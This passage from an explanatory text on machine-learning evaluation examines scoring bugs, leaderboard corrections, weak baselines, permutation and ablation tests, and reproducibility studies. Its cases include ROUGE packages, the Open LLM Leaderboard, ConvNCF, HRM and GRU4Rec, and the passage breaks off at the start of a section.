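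Lin's original program, ROUGE-1.5.5, is an old Perl script that is awkward to install, so other programmers wrote packages, mostly in Python, that either run the script or compute the score themselves. In *Rogue Scores* (ACL 2023), Max Grusky compared 17 of these packages with Lin's script on the same summaries. A correct package should reproduce the script's scores under the same options, but many didn't.

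Grusky also reviewed 2,834 papers that reported ROUGE scores. Most left out details needed to reproduce the scores, such as the package or its options. Of the ROUGE package citations Grusky found, 76% were to software with scoring errors. Grusky estimates that thousands of papers have used faulty packages, but nobody can list them because so few papers name their software.

Whether these errors changed any rankings depends on where each team got its baseline scores. If a team scored every system with the same faulty package, the errors probably moved all the scores in the same direction and left most of the order intact. If the team copied the baselines' scores from older papers, as often happens, the table may compare scores from different packages. Grusky showed the danger with a spoof model, Rogue-3, which seemed to beat the best systems by a huge margin but was only the standard crude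 baseline, the first three sentences of the article, scored in an unorthodox way. Real cases will be much less extreme, but leading systems are often only about a point apart, and a different package or option can easily move a score by that much.

### Three corrections to the Open LLM Leaderboard

One remedy is for a single organisation to run every model with the same code. From 2023 to 2025, Hugging Face did this on its Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked language models with publicly available weights. Hugging Face had to correct the scoring code three times.

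MMLU is a test of about 14,000 four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. In June 2023 readers noticed that LLaMA, a family of models from Meta, had much lower MMLU scores on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face investigated in *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* (2023) and found three versions of the test in use, each with a different method for determining a model's answer.

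The original code, from the test's creators in Berkeley, compared the probabilities that the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D, and took the highest. HELM, a set of tests from Stanford, counted an answer as correct only if the right letter was the most likely of all the words and symbols the model could produce next, so an answer could be marked wrong even when the right letter was ahead of the other three. The leaderboard used a third version, from the research group EleutherAI, which compared the probabilities of the full answers, including both the letter and the text. The wording of an option then matters, because a long or unusual sentence has a low probability even when it is correct. The three versions also used slightly different prompts.

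| Model | Original code | HELM | EleutherAI's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 0.636 | 0.637 | 0.488 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.584 | 0.583 | 0.457 |
| Falcon 40B | 0.558 | 0.571 | 0.527 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 0.262 | 0.256 | 0.333 |

The choice of scoring code changed the ranking. Falcon 40B, a new model from the United Arab Emirates, was four points ahead of LLaMA 65B on the leaderboard but almost eight behind it under the original code. EleutherAI's version gave the strong models lower scores and GPT-NeoX a higher one, though GPT-NeoX is close to guessing in the other two columns. None of the three versions contained an obvious bug, and each was a reasonable way to get an answer out of a model. The error was treating their results as scores on the same test. EleutherAI changed its code to match the original, and Hugging Face reran the models.

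Hugging Face added the DROP benchmark to its Open LLM Leaderboard in November 2023. DROP asks questions about a passage of text, many with numerical answers, and scores the overlap between the words in the model's answer and those in the correct one. Most models scored below 10 out of 100, which *Open LLM Leaderboard: DROP deep dive* (2023) traced to two bugs.

Before comparing answers, the scoring code converted numbers to a standard form, so that "10" became "10.0". It found the numbers by splitting the text at spaces but not at line breaks. If a model wrote "10", started a new line and went on to produce another passage, the code treated "10" and the next word as one string and didn't convert it. The correct answer was converted to "10.0", so the two didn't match. The program also stopped the model at the first full stop, which cut 12.25 to "12", so no model could get a decimal right.

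The first fault affected only models that tended to start a new line after a number, and the second only questions with decimal answers. The bugs could therefore change the order of the models as well as lower all their scores. Because the leaderboard ranked models by their average over several tests, how often a model started a new line after a number could affect its overall rank. Hugging Face estimated that rerunning everything would take about eight years on a single graphics processor, and it removed DROP instead.

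The last correction concerned MATH-Hard, which contains 1,324 of the hardest problems from a collection of competition mathematics questions. A later edition of the leaderboard included it. Models were told to end with a fixed sentence containing their answer. The code searched for that sentence, turned the answer into a mathematical expression and compared it with the correct one. It could fail at any of these steps, for instance if a model put its answer in a box instead of using the sentence, or wrote an interval in a form the code couldn't read.

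*Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports that Hugging Face rescored all 3,751 models on the leaderboard with Math-Verify, a more tolerant checker it had written. On average, a model gained 61 correct answers, or nearly five percentage points. The gains were uneven because the old checker had partly measured whether a model formatted its answers in the expected way. DeepSeek's models almost tripled their scores, and Nvidia's AceMath models moved to the top of the MATH-Hard ranking.

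People used this column to find out which models were good at mathematics, though formatting matters to some users, such as programmers whose software has to read the answers. A tolerant checker can accept wrong answers, so higher scores alone don't prove that the new marking is better. The case for it is fairly strong here because many of the answers the old marking rejected were plainly equal to the correct ones.

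### The Long-Range Graph Benchmark

A scoring error changed the order of the models on the leaderboard. In a well-known case from graph learning, a scoring error mattered less than how researchers had prepared the data and tuned the baselines.

The Long-Range Graph Benchmark (2022) is a set of five graph datasets for testing whether a network can combine information from distant nodes. Ordinary graph neural networks pass information between neighbours one step at a time, which should put them at a disadvantage to graph transformers, which let every node use information from every other node directly. In the published results, graph transformers did clearly better, as expected. In *Where Did the Gap Go?* (2023), Tönshoff, Ritzert and colleagues retested several ordinary networks and GPS, a leading graph transformer.

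In two of the datasets, each node is a patch of a photograph, described by its position and statistics about its colours. These numbers are on different scales, and the benchmark's code passed them to the networks without rescaling them. Computer vision researchers routinely rescale such inputs so that each has an average of 0 and a similar spread. Tönshoff and colleagues did this and also ran a basic search for good settings for every network. The table compares GPS with one of the ordinary networks. Higher scores are better on all three datasets.

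| Dataset | Ordinary network, published | Ordinary network, rerun | GPS, published | GPS, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peptides-func (GCN) | 0.593 | 0.686 | 0.654 | 0.653 |
| PascalVOC-SP (GatedGCN) | 0.287 | 0.388 | 0.375 | 0.444 |
| COCO-SP (GatedGCN) | 0.264 | 0.292 | 0.341 | 0.388 |

On Peptides-func, where the task is to predict what small protein-like molecules do, the ranking reversed. GPS scored the same as before, but the ordinary network went from six points behind to three points ahead. The original baselines had poor settings, such as too simple a final stage for turning the network's output into a prediction. Rescaled image features can't be the reason, because this dataset has no photographs. The baseline in the hypothetical table at the start was also too low, but that was due to a faulty line of code, and there was none here.

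On the two photograph datasets, every network improved and GPS stayed ahead. Its lead narrowed from about nine points to six on PascalVOC-SP but widened from about eight to ten on COCO-SP. Graph transformers may therefore have a real advantage on some of the benchmark's tasks. The benchmark's designers chose these tasks because they seemed to need long-range information, which is now in doubt for Peptides-func.

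The scoring fault affected the fifth dataset, PCQM-Contact, where a network predicts which atoms in a molecule are close to each other in space. The score is the mean reciprocal rank, as in the knowledge-graph studies. For each true contact, the code ranks the correct atom among all the candidates. But an atom can have several contacts, and the benchmark's code treated the other correct atoms in the list as wrong answers.

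Suppose an atom has three true contacts and a perfect network ranks them first, second and third. The code gives the network a score of (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) / 3, or 0.61. If the code removed the other true contacts before ranking each one, as is usual for this measure, the score would be 1. The code also allowed an atom to be a candidate for contact with itself. Many networks score a pair by how similar its two atoms look, and an atom is most similar to itself. If each atom ranks first in its own list, the three contacts move down to second, third and fourth, and the score falls to 0.36.

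Removing wrongly included candidates can only move the right answer up the ranking, so the correction raised every network's score. Afterwards the ordinary networks and GPS were close together, and the main effect was on the overall level of the scores. Later researchers might mistake the gap between a new network's corrected score of 0.45 and an old, uncorrected score of 0.33 for a breakthrough. Repairing the data loader in forecasting also makes old and new scores incomparable, but there the corrected scores look worse, so a team that fixes the fault puts itself at a disadvantage.

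## How can a model score well when its architecture does not suit the data?

The traffic-sign network that could not tell "turn left" from "turn right" was an invented example of a mismatched architecture, but research on recommender systems provides a real one. Several teams applied a kind of network designed for photographs to tables whose rows and columns are in arbitrary order. Their systems scored well, and they credited the network.

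### Treating a table of products as a picture

Matrix factorisation, for years the dominant way to build a recommender system, starts from records of what people have chosen. It gives each user a list of K numbers, p, and each item a list of K numbers, q. Researchers call such a list an embedding and its entries latent factors. The predicted score is

score = p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + p_K q_K

The numbers start out random, and training adjusts them until the items people chose score higher than the ones they didn't. Nobody decides in advance what factor 1 or factor 2 will stand for.

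He, Du and colleagues (2018), in *Outer Product-based Neural Collaborative Filtering*, thought this formula too simple, because it multiplies each of the user's factors only by the item's factor in the same position. Their system, ConvNCF, multiplies every user factor by every item factor, which gives a table known as the outer product. For a user with factors (2, 0, 1) and an item with factors (1, 3, 2), the table is:

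| | Item factor 1 (1) | Item factor 2 (3) | Item factor 3 (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| User factor 1 (2) | **2** | 6 | 4 |
| User factor 2 (0) | 0 | **0** | 0 |
| User factor 3 (1) | 1 | 3 | **2** |

The diagonal cells, in bold, add up to 4, the score from matrix factorisation. He and colleagues say that the other cells capture correlations between the embedding dimensions. (A statistician wouldn't call them that, since each is a single product for one user and one item.)

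ConvNCF uses 64 factors, so its table is 64 by 64. He and colleagues point out that an image has the same format, and they therefore fed the table to a convolutional neural network, which slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across its input to detect the same pattern everywhere. Each filter covers two cells by two, and each of the six layers halves the width of the table until one cell remains. This takes about 20,000 weights, whereas one layer that connects every cell to every output would need more than eight million.

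Convolutional filters work on photographs because neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same object and an edge looks much the same anywhere in the image. ConvNCF needs its table to have a similar structure, with adjacent cells related in a way that distant cells are not.

Two other systems rely on the same assumption. *CFM*, by Xin, Chen and colleagues, stacks one such table for each pair of features, such as the user and the previous song, and runs three-dimensional filters through the stack. *CoupledCF*, from a third team, learns its embeddings together with the convolutional network instead of taking them from a model trained earlier.

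### Reordering the factors

Suppose somebody reorders the factors of every user and every item in the same way, so that position k now holds the old factor π(k). The prediction stays the same, and the table changes:

Σ p_π(k) q_π(k) = Σ p_k q_k, because both sides add the same K products in a different order.

The value in row x and column y changes from p_x q_y to p_π(x) q_π(y), so values that were in adjacent cells may end up far apart.

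In the small example, swapping the first two factors turns the rows (2, 6, 4), (0, 0, 0), (1, 3, 2) into (0, 0, 0), (6, 2, 4), (3, 1, 2). The diagonal still adds up to 4, but the two nonzero rows are now next to each other. With 64 factors there are about 10⁸⁹ possible orders. Matrix factorisation works equally well with any of them, so the order after training depends on the random numbers used in training.

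Ferrari Dacrema, Parroni and colleagues (2020) made this argument and tested it in *Critically Examining the Claimed Value of Convolutions over User-Item Embedding Maps*. They note that it doesn't cover every method, since PureSVD sorts its factors by importance. It is also weaker for CoupledCF, because a system that learns its embeddings and filters together could in principle place related factors next to each other.

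They therefore ran the test on ConvNCF and CFM only. They shuffled the order of the factors in each system's starting embeddings in 20 different ways and trained the convolutional network from scratch each time, using the original teams' code, data and settings. If the filters had been using local patterns, the accuracy should have changed with the order.

The scores below are NDCG at a cut-off of 10, which measures how high a system ranks an item that the researchers hid from it. The score is 1 if the hidden item comes first, 0.63 if second, 0.29 if tenth and 0 if lower. Each figure is an average over the 20 orders, followed by the standard deviation.

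| System | Without convolution | With convolution |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNCF (Yelp, business reviews) | 0.1576 ± 0 | 0.1623 ± 0.0008 |
| CFM (Last.fm, music) | 0.1230 ± 0 | 0.1730 ± 0.0398 |

Changing the order of the factors makes almost no difference to ConvNCF's score. The paper draws the same conclusion for CFM, describing the standard deviation of both systems as almost zero. That is wrong for CFM, whose standard deviation of 0.0398 is 23% of its average score.

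The most likely explanation is that one of the 20 runs collapsed and the order of the factors made little difference to the rest. If one run scored zero and the other 19 all had the same score, the standard deviation would be 1/√19, or 22.9%, of the average. The reported value is 23.0% for NDCG and 22.9% for the paper's other measure, the hit rate, which is the share of hidden items that reach the top ten. The 19 good runs would then have scored about 0.182, close to the 0.184 that CFM scored in a separate comparison.

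Even if that is right, an unlucky order may have caused the collapse, or CFM's training may sometimes fail in any order. Twenty runs with the order unchanged would have helped distinguish these explanations, but the paper doesn't report any. The permutation test therefore supports the argument well for ConvNCF but only weakly for CFM.

### Removing parts of the table

Shuffling tests whether the table's layout matters, but the off-diagonal cells could be useful in any layout. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues tested this with two ablations. In one, they trained each system on the whole table, then set either the off-diagonal or the diagonal cells to zero when making recommendations. In the other, they set the cells to zero before training, so the network never saw them. For CoupledCF, they averaged the results over 20 random splits.

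| System | Whole table | Trained on all, diagonal only at test | Trained on all, off-diagonal only at test | Retrained on diagonal only | Retrained on off-diagonal only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNCF | 0.1623 | 0.1622 | 0.0193 | 0.1632 | 0.1522 |
| CFM | 0.1730 | 0.1730 | 0.0015 | 0.1805 | 0.0011 |
| CoupledCF | 0.5272 | 0.5404 | 0.5137 | 0.5763 | 0.5503 |

ConvNCF and CFM score as well with only the table's diagonal as with the whole table. The diagonal holds exactly the 64 products that matrix factorisation adds up, so the network is only combining those products more flexibly than a sum would. The other 4,032 cells, which were the reason for building the table, contribute nothing measurable.

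The score of 0.0193 is weaker evidence than it seems. The network was trained with the diagonal present, so it may fail simply because it has never seen zeros there. When Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues retrained ConvNCF on the off-diagonal cells, it scored 0.1522, not far below plain matrix factorisation. Those cells do contain information, but it seems to be the same information as in the diagonal.

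A little algebra shows why. Every cell is a product of one user factor and one item factor, so three off-diagonal cells are enough to work out a diagonal one (as long as none of them is zero):

p₁q₁ = (p₁q₂ × p₃q₁) / p₃q₂

In the small example this gives (6 × 1) / 3 = 2, the first diagonal cell. All 4,096 numbers in the table are computed from the 128 in the two embeddings, so the table gives the network no information beyond what the embeddings contain.

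By contrast, CoupledCF's scores change little in the first ablation whichever cells are missing, perhaps because it also contains a second network that doesn't use the table. Retraining it on the diagonal alone raised its score from 0.527 to 0.576, and Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues think the other cells were adding noise.

### Where the published gains came from

If the table adds nothing, the gains in the original papers must have another explanation. He and colleagues reported an NDCG of 0.1600 for ConvNCF on Yelp against 0.1447 for matrix factorisation, a gain of 11%. In the 2020 rerun, matrix factorisation reached 0.1576, and the gain shrank to 3%. Most of the published gain seems to have come from an undertrained baseline.

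Ferrari Dacrema et al. (2019), in *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*, had already looked into how the ConvNCF team set up its comparison. The team gave all its baselines an embedding size of 64, although the best size depends on the method and the dataset. The released code also chose the number of passes through the training data by looking at the test scores, which is leakage. (The ConvNCF paper describes averaging the last ten passes once training had settled.)

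The comparison also left out some old and simple methods. He and colleagues compared ConvNCF with a popularity list, matrix factorisation and three neural networks. The CFM paper used a popularity list, the model that CFM extends, two neural networks and ConvNCF itself. Neither paper included a nearest-neighbour method, which recommends items that share past customers with the items a user already has. For the 2020 study, Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues tuned several such methods with 50 trials each on validation data. The table shows NDCG at a cut-off of 10.

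| Method | Yelp | Last.fm | MovieLens (films) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular items | 0.066 | 0.001 | 0.345 |
| Item neighbours | 0.206 | 0.469 | 0.549 |
| User neighbours | 0.170 | 0.477 | 0.570 |
| SLIM (linear regression) | 0.190 | 0.527 | 0.601 |
| iALS (matrix factorisation) | 0.168 | 0.502 | 0.593 |
| Convolutional system | 0.161 (ConvNCF) | 0.184 (CFM) | 0.578 (CoupledCF) |

An item-based neighbour method beats ConvNCF by 28%. On Last.fm, CFM scores about 0.18, up from 0.123 for the model it extends, but this is still well under half the score of a non-neural method. CoupledCF does best of the three, beating both neighbour methods but losing to SLIM and iALS.

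Weak baselines spread when each new paper reuses the previous paper's baselines. ConvNCF became a baseline for CFM within a year, and the 2019 analysis found that researchers were treating another neural method as a strong competitor although it often lost to simpler ones. The time needed for tuning probably contributes. ConvNCF takes about 24 hours to train on a good graphics processor, so a team that wants to beat it has a strong incentive to copy its published settings instead of searching for better ones.

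The original teams ran their own ablations. Du, He and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling Embedding Dimension Correlations via Convolutional Neural Collaborative Filtering*, extended ConvNCF and compared it with an ordinary network that received the same table. The convolutional version performed clearly better and was more stable, which they took as support for convolution. But the ordinary network had about a thousand times as many weights, so it may have done worse because it was harder to train, and the result would have been the same if neighbouring cells had nothing in common. They also compared ConvNCF with networks that use only the diagonal products and credited the difference to the extra cells, but those networks differed from ConvNCF in several other ways. Nobody compared ConvNCF with and without the off-diagonal cells until 2020.

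Du and colleagues also defended the comparison with images by arguing that a convolutional network doesn't need every region of its input to follow the same rule, since the border of a photograph differs from its centre. That is true of photographs, but an edge looks much the same at the border as at the centre, so it makes sense to detect both with the same weights. In ConvNCF's table, any similarity between the block in rows 1 and 2 and the block in rows 5 and 6 arose by chance in the shuffle.

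Neither the ConvNCF nor the CFM team appears to have published a reply to the 2020 study. *A Survey on Accuracy-oriented Neural Recommendation* (2021) repeats the claim that such systems explicitly capture correlations between embedding dimensions, and its only reservations are about their complexity and running time. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues don't rule out convolution over embeddings, but they think somebody would first have to find a way to build the table so that the closeness of two cells means something.

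### Do transformers notice the order of a time series?

Matrix factorisation has no order for a network to use, but a time series does, and critics suspected that transformers used for forecasting were missing it.

A transformer's central operation, attention, takes a weighted sum of its inputs, with weights that depend on each input's content and not its position. Like the sum in matrix factorisation, the result is the same whatever the order of the inputs. Transformers therefore need extra information about position, usually a label that the code adds to each input. *You May Not Need Order in Time Series Forecasting* (2019) treated this insensitivity to order as an advantage, because a transformer could then learn from time steps picked at random from a long history.

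In *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* (2022), Zeng and colleagues compared transformers with DLinear and other linear models. They shuffled the past measurements that each model receives, which should make a model that uses their order do much worse. In every case, the errors of the linear models rose by more, on average, than those of the transformers. Zeng and colleagues concluded that the transformers preserved little of the order, which they considered a serious weakness.

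Their own results are less one-sided. In one of the tests, full shuffling raised the errors of two transformers by 73% and 57% on average, so those models must have been using the order. Comparing percentage increases also favours the model that was more accurate to begin with. Suppose that any model has an error of 0.4 without the order. A linear model that starts at 0.2 then gets 100% worse and a transformer that starts at 0.3 gets 33% worse, but part of that difference only reflects the linear model's lower starting error.

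Later transformers did better on this test. *tsGT* (2024) introduced one in direct response to Zeng and colleagues. Shuffling the model's input at prediction time raised its root mean squared error by a factor of at least 3.5 in every reported comparison, and once by a factor of 12. The model also beat DLinear. The study of dropped batches showed that PatchTST and FEDformer did too on the ETTh2 data, and Brigato and colleagues found that no model won consistently. The criticism of the early transformers was probably fair, but the broad claim that transformers can't use the order of a series has not held up.

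A sharp drop after shuffling doesn't show which part of a model was using the order. *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?* (2024) tested forecasting systems built around a large language model, a transformer trained on text. It shuffled the input in three ways, both for the full systems and for versions without the language model. The full systems' performance fell no more than that of the versions without it, so the language model was not what made them sensitive to order.

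*Approximation Rate of the Transformer Architecture for Sequence Modeling* (2023) reports that swapping the first ten values of every sequence with the last ten didn't hurt the transformer's performance. The transformer could still have used order, because if value 3 always moves to the same new position, a model with position labels can learn to look for it there. Shuffling each input differently destroys the information about order, but applying the same rearrangement to every input keeps all of it and only changes which values are neighbours.

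Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues wanted to know whether ConvNCF gained anything from neighbouring cells, and the fixed rearrangements they used were the right way to test this.

### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

An architecture can also suit its data reasonably well and still get credit for results that come from other parts of the system. In June 2025, Sapient, an AI laboratory in Singapore, published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which its designers said was inspired by the brain. A slow module plans and a fast module works out the details. With only 27 million weights, HRM scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid.

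ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, then examined what had produced HRM's score in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025). HRM solved 32% of a hidden set of 100 puzzles. ARC Prize considered the fall from 41% on the public puzzles to be on the high side of normal variation and found no sign that the model had merely fitted those puzzles.

ARC Prize replaced HRM's two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and kept the rest of the system unchanged. Without any tuning, the transformer scored within about five percentage points of HRM. HRM uses more computation than a transformer with the same number of weights, which may explain part of the gap.

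Other parts of the system mattered much more. HRM feeds its answer back into itself to improve it over several rounds, a procedure the original paper describes in little detail. Going from one round to two added 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled the score. Most of this benefit came from using several rounds during training. A model trained with up to 16 rounds scored more than 15 points higher on its first answers than a model trained with one.

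HRM also trains on many altered copies of each puzzle, with the grids rotated or the colours swapped. The paper used 1,000 copies, but 300 did nearly as well.

HRM trains on the example pairs of the 400 puzzles it later has to solve, but not on their answers, so this is not leakage. Each puzzle has an identifying code, and HRM can only work on puzzles whose codes were in its training data. When ARC Prize trained it on those 400 puzzles and left out the other 560, its score fell from 41% to 31%. ARC Prize calls this drop relatively small, though it is a quarter of the score. The result does show that most of the performance comes from fitting the particular puzzles HRM has to solve. Sapient's researchers told ARC Prize that showing the model the example pairs directly worked well on larger datasets but worse on a small one like ARC.

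Later research has mostly accepted this account. *How to Train Your HRM* assumes that the model has to train on the puzzles it will face, and studies how best to do so with limited computing time. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, still call HRM's performance extraordinary, but found that it can fail on a puzzle with a single unknown cell. They blame a broken assumption in the design, that the repeated computation settles on a stable answer.

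### What the two tests can prove

How small an effect a permutation test can detect depends on how much the results vary between runs. ConvNCF's results varied so little that retraining it without the off-diagonal cells would probably have revealed a benefit of even 0.001 from them. For CFM, a benefit of 0.01 could have gone unnoticed. A test that finds no effect should therefore be reported with repeated runs in the original order, and ideally with a test on data where order is known to matter. For example, scrambling the pixels of every photograph in the same way should make a convolutional network worse at recognising them, and if it doesn't, the test isn't sensitive enough.

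When accuracy stays the same after a fixed shuffle, the model isn't benefiting from the original arrangement. This doesn't show whether the model is good, or whether a different architecture would find something in the data. ConvNCF kept its small gain of 0.0047 over matrix factorisation in every order, and an extra network that exploits no particular structure in the data can easily add that much.

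Ablations can mislead when two parts of a model do the same job. ConvNCF performs well without its off-diagonal cells and nearly as well without its diagonal, so someone who removed only one of them could conclude that it was dispensable. For the same reason, ablation results don't add up to shares of a score. ARC Prize's figures can't be used to work out how many of the 41 points come from the rounds of revision and how many from the altered copies, because each figure depends on everything else staying in place.

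How researchers remove a part of a model also matters. Switching the part off in a trained model shows how much that model relies on it, while retraining without it shows whether a model could do without it. Retraining is usually the fairer test of a claim about architecture, but the smaller model may need new settings to perform its best. Both tests also need the right code, since a library's version of a method may differ greatly from the original despite having the same name.

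Neither test would have exposed the weak baselines. Someone could have shuffled ConvNCF's factors and removed its cells, concluded that only the diagonal contributed to its score, and published a smaller, faster version that scored just as well. Item neighbours would still have beaten that version by more than a quarter.

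## What does re-implementing a method reveal, and what errors does it add?

Other researchers discovered ConvNCF's weak baselines by repeating the comparison. Researchers can repeat an experiment in several ways, and some errors show up only in the most laborious.

### Three ways to repeat an experiment

The easiest way to check the traffic-sign team's results is to rerun the team's code on its data. This shows whether the released code produces the published score, but it also repeats any fault in the code or data. Rerunning the gzip team's program, for example, repeats its lenient rule for ties.

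A more demanding check is to write new code from the paper's description and run it on the same data. A second programmer is unlikely to make the same mistake, so this can expose bugs in the original code. If the paper left out a setting, the two scores may also differ, but the difference alone doesn't show the cause.

The third option is to rebuild everything, with new code and new photographs. Only this check would reveal that test photographs had copies in the training set. Dividing the old photographs again at random would not reveal the copies, because they would again land on both sides. But a lower score now has at least three possible causes: a fault in the original, a fault in the new code, or harder photographs.

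| Fault in the original experiment | Does rerunning show it? | Does new code on the same data show it? | Does new code on new data show it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published score came from other settings | Yes | As a gap | As a gap |
| Scoring code looks up the right answer | No | Yes | Yes |
| Paper leaves out a constant | No | As a gap | As a gap |
| Test photographs have copies in the training set | No | No | Yes |
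| Baselines had poor settings | Only if somebody tunes them again | Only if somebody tunes them again | Only if somebody tunes them again |

Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, tried to reproduce 22 highly cited papers to measure how much it helps to have the original materials. They spent at most 40 hours on each paper. They at least partly reproduced six of the seven papers that came with code and data, and five of the 15 that came with data only. Five of the ten failures in the data-only group produced no result, often because time ran out, so those five are not evidence that the papers were wrong.

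Gundersen and colleagues count a reproduction as successful if it gets an identical outcome or different numbers that support the same conclusion. Both criteria require agreement with the paper, so a paper with a silent error would pass if the error recurred. They also cite an earlier project in which Edward Raff tried to re-implement the algorithms of 255 papers without using the authors' code. He succeeded with 63.5%, and with 84% after contacting the authors, so many papers had evidently left out something a programmer needed to know.

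### Neural recommenders against simple methods

In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) collected 18 papers on neural recommenders from four leading conferences between 2015 and 2018. If code or data was missing, they wrote to the authors and waited 30 days. They got seven of the 18 methods working with the original code, then added baselines of their own.

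They separated the code that trained each model from the code that scored it, so that the same scoring code could also test simple methods. These included nearest-neighbour methods based on items and on users, and a method that recommends the items a random walk along the links between customers and their purchases would probably reach. Each simple method got 35 rounds of tuning, while the neural methods kept the settings that their original papers had reported as best for the same data.

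Six of the seven neural methods often performed worse than at least one simple method. On Epinions, a product review dataset, the neural method CMN ranked the item a user had actually chosen in its top five in 42% of tests. Recommending the same most popular items to everyone did so in 54%. The CMN paper did not include this comparison.

The seventh method, Mult-VAE, beat the simple methods by 10% to 20%. Its lead over SLIM, the linear method that also beat CoupledCF, was at most 5%, and on the Netflix data that lead was close to zero on one of the two measures. In a later, larger study, Ferrari Dacrema et al. found that simple methods could beat 11 of 12 reproducible neural systems.

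Getting the old code to run also turned up faults, as with SpectralCF. Its team had published its training and test files for MovieLens, a set of film ratings. On those files, SpectralCF's recall (the share of hidden films that reached the top 20) was 50% higher than that of the best simple method. The team had not published its files for two other datasets, so Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues made their own random splits. On those splits, SpectralCF did worse than even a list of the most popular items.

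The SpectralCF paper described a random split of the MovieLens data, which should leave films about equally popular in the training and test files. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues checked this with the Gini index, which is 0 if all films have equally many ratings and approaches 1 if a few films have nearly all of them. A random split gave about 0.79 for both files, but the published test file had 0.92, so popular films dominated it far more than a random split would be expected to produce. When they used a random split, SpectralCF's recall was 18.4%, against 18.5% for the popularity list and 29.1% for the best simple method. The SpectralCF team did not explain the difference. Rerunning the team's code on its own files would have confirmed the published result without revealing the problem with the split.

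MCRec and NCF had the same leak as ConvNCF, because their code used test scores to choose the number of training passes. MCRec's code also picked the best pass separately for each metric and computed one ranking score in an unusual way that the paper didn't mention. It contained hard-coded information about MovieLens, so other researchers couldn't prepare the remaining datasets.

Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues instead used validation data to choose how many training passes NCF made. NCF still clearly beat the neighbour methods on MovieLens but lost to SLIM. On Pinterest data, two simple methods beat it on every measure. Several papers published after NCF had nonetheless used it as a leading baseline.

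### The same problems in 2025

Shehzad, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach (2025) repeated the exercise in *A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models*, for recommenders designed to infer why a customer is browsing. They found 13 recent papers in highly ranked conferences and journals and got the code for five (38%) to run, almost the same share as in 2019. Each of the five performed worse than at least one older, simpler method.

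The table gives recall over the top 10 recommendations for IDS4NR and the top 20 for the others. The rows are not comparable with each other because the teams prepared their data differently.

| System and dataset | Published | Authors' code, rerun | Best simple method |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGCF, Gowalla | 0.179 | 0.133 | 0.183 |
| KGIN, Alibaba-iFashion | 0.114 | 0.102 | 0.122 |
| IDS4NR, Amazon Music | 0.136 | 0.106 | 0.219 |
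| DCCF, Gowalla | 0.187 | 0.189 | 0.245 |
| BIGCF, Gowalla | 0.208 | 0.206 | 0.245 |

DCCF and BIGCF are perfectly reproducible, and both lose to the simple method by a wide margin. The original comparisons were flawed because both teams fixed the embedding size of all their baselines at a small value instead of tuning it. The BIGCF paper's scores for most of the baselines it shares with DCCF are also identical to those in the DCCF paper. IDS4NR's result is more excusable than the others because its designers also wanted novel recommendations, and it did well on novelty.

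Rerunning a method with its released settings can understate its performance, as happened with DGCF. The released settings were the same for all three datasets, and with them the score fell far short of the published one. Another group re-implemented DGCF, tuned it, and reached 0.173 on Gowalla. Shehzad and colleagues got similar results when they used that group's settings in the original code. The method therefore worked roughly as published, and the released settings had caused the low score.

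The rerun of KGIN on Last-FM, a music dataset, gave more than twice the published recall. Shehzad and colleagues found leakage between training and test data for 17,290 of 23,566 users. They merged the training and test files, removed the duplicates and made a new split. Many of the simple methods beat KGIN on the new split, as they did on its other two datasets.

The simple methods had not benefited from the leak. Item neighbours had a recall of 0.182 on the files with the leak and 0.234 on the new split, possibly because recommender code usually skips items that a customer already has, so a leaked item counts as a miss. A leak can therefore change how methods compare without raising every score.

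Shehzad and colleagues don't conclude that complex recommenders are useless. They cite another study in which such models beat carefully tuned older ones, and their own sample covers a single subfield. But training time also matters. On Alibaba-iFashion, they took almost 33 hours to train KGIN and less than three minutes to prepare an item-neighbour method that scored higher.

### Six copies of GRU4Rec

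Those studies ran each new method on its authors' code. Papers often run their baselines on other people's re-implementations, which can contain errors of their own.

GRU4Rec, first published in 2015, predicts which product a shopper will click next. It uses a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a network component that reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running summary called the hidden state. After each click, the model scores every product by how well the product's embedding matches the hidden state. Researchers often use GRU4Rec as a baseline. The official implementation relies on Theano, a discontinued library, so other programmers have rewritten it for newer libraries.

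Hidasi and Czapp (2023), in *The Effect of Third Party Implementations on Reproducibility*, compared six reimplementations of GRU4Rec with the official code. They immediately excluded the version in Microsoft Recommenders, a popular collection of recommendation algorithms. It shares so little with the original, beyond the name and the use of GRU layers, that its scores don't measure GRU4Rec's performance. It takes product categories as an extra input, trains on sequences of equal length, and runs a separate network on every pairing of a shopper's state with a product. The last step is so slow that the model cannot rank even a small shop's catalogue in reasonable time, and Microsoft's example ranks only 50 products.

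Hidasi and Czapp ran the other five re-implementations on five datasets of shopping sessions, with between 750,000 and 68 million training clicks each. They tuned the official version for each dataset with 200 trials and used the same settings for the re-implementations wherever the code supported them.

They then repaired the copies in up to four cumulative steps. For the "out-of-the-box" version, they fixed only what stopped the code from running properly. Next they corrected the code that makes predictions at test time, then the training bugs that an experienced user would easily notice, and finally the obscure ones. They never added missing features to the copies, but switched off the same features in the official version and measured how much its score fell. The gap between the full and reduced official versions shows how much the missing features lower the score, and the gap between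 the reduced version and a copy shows roughly how much the copy's bugs lower it.

### How the bugs work

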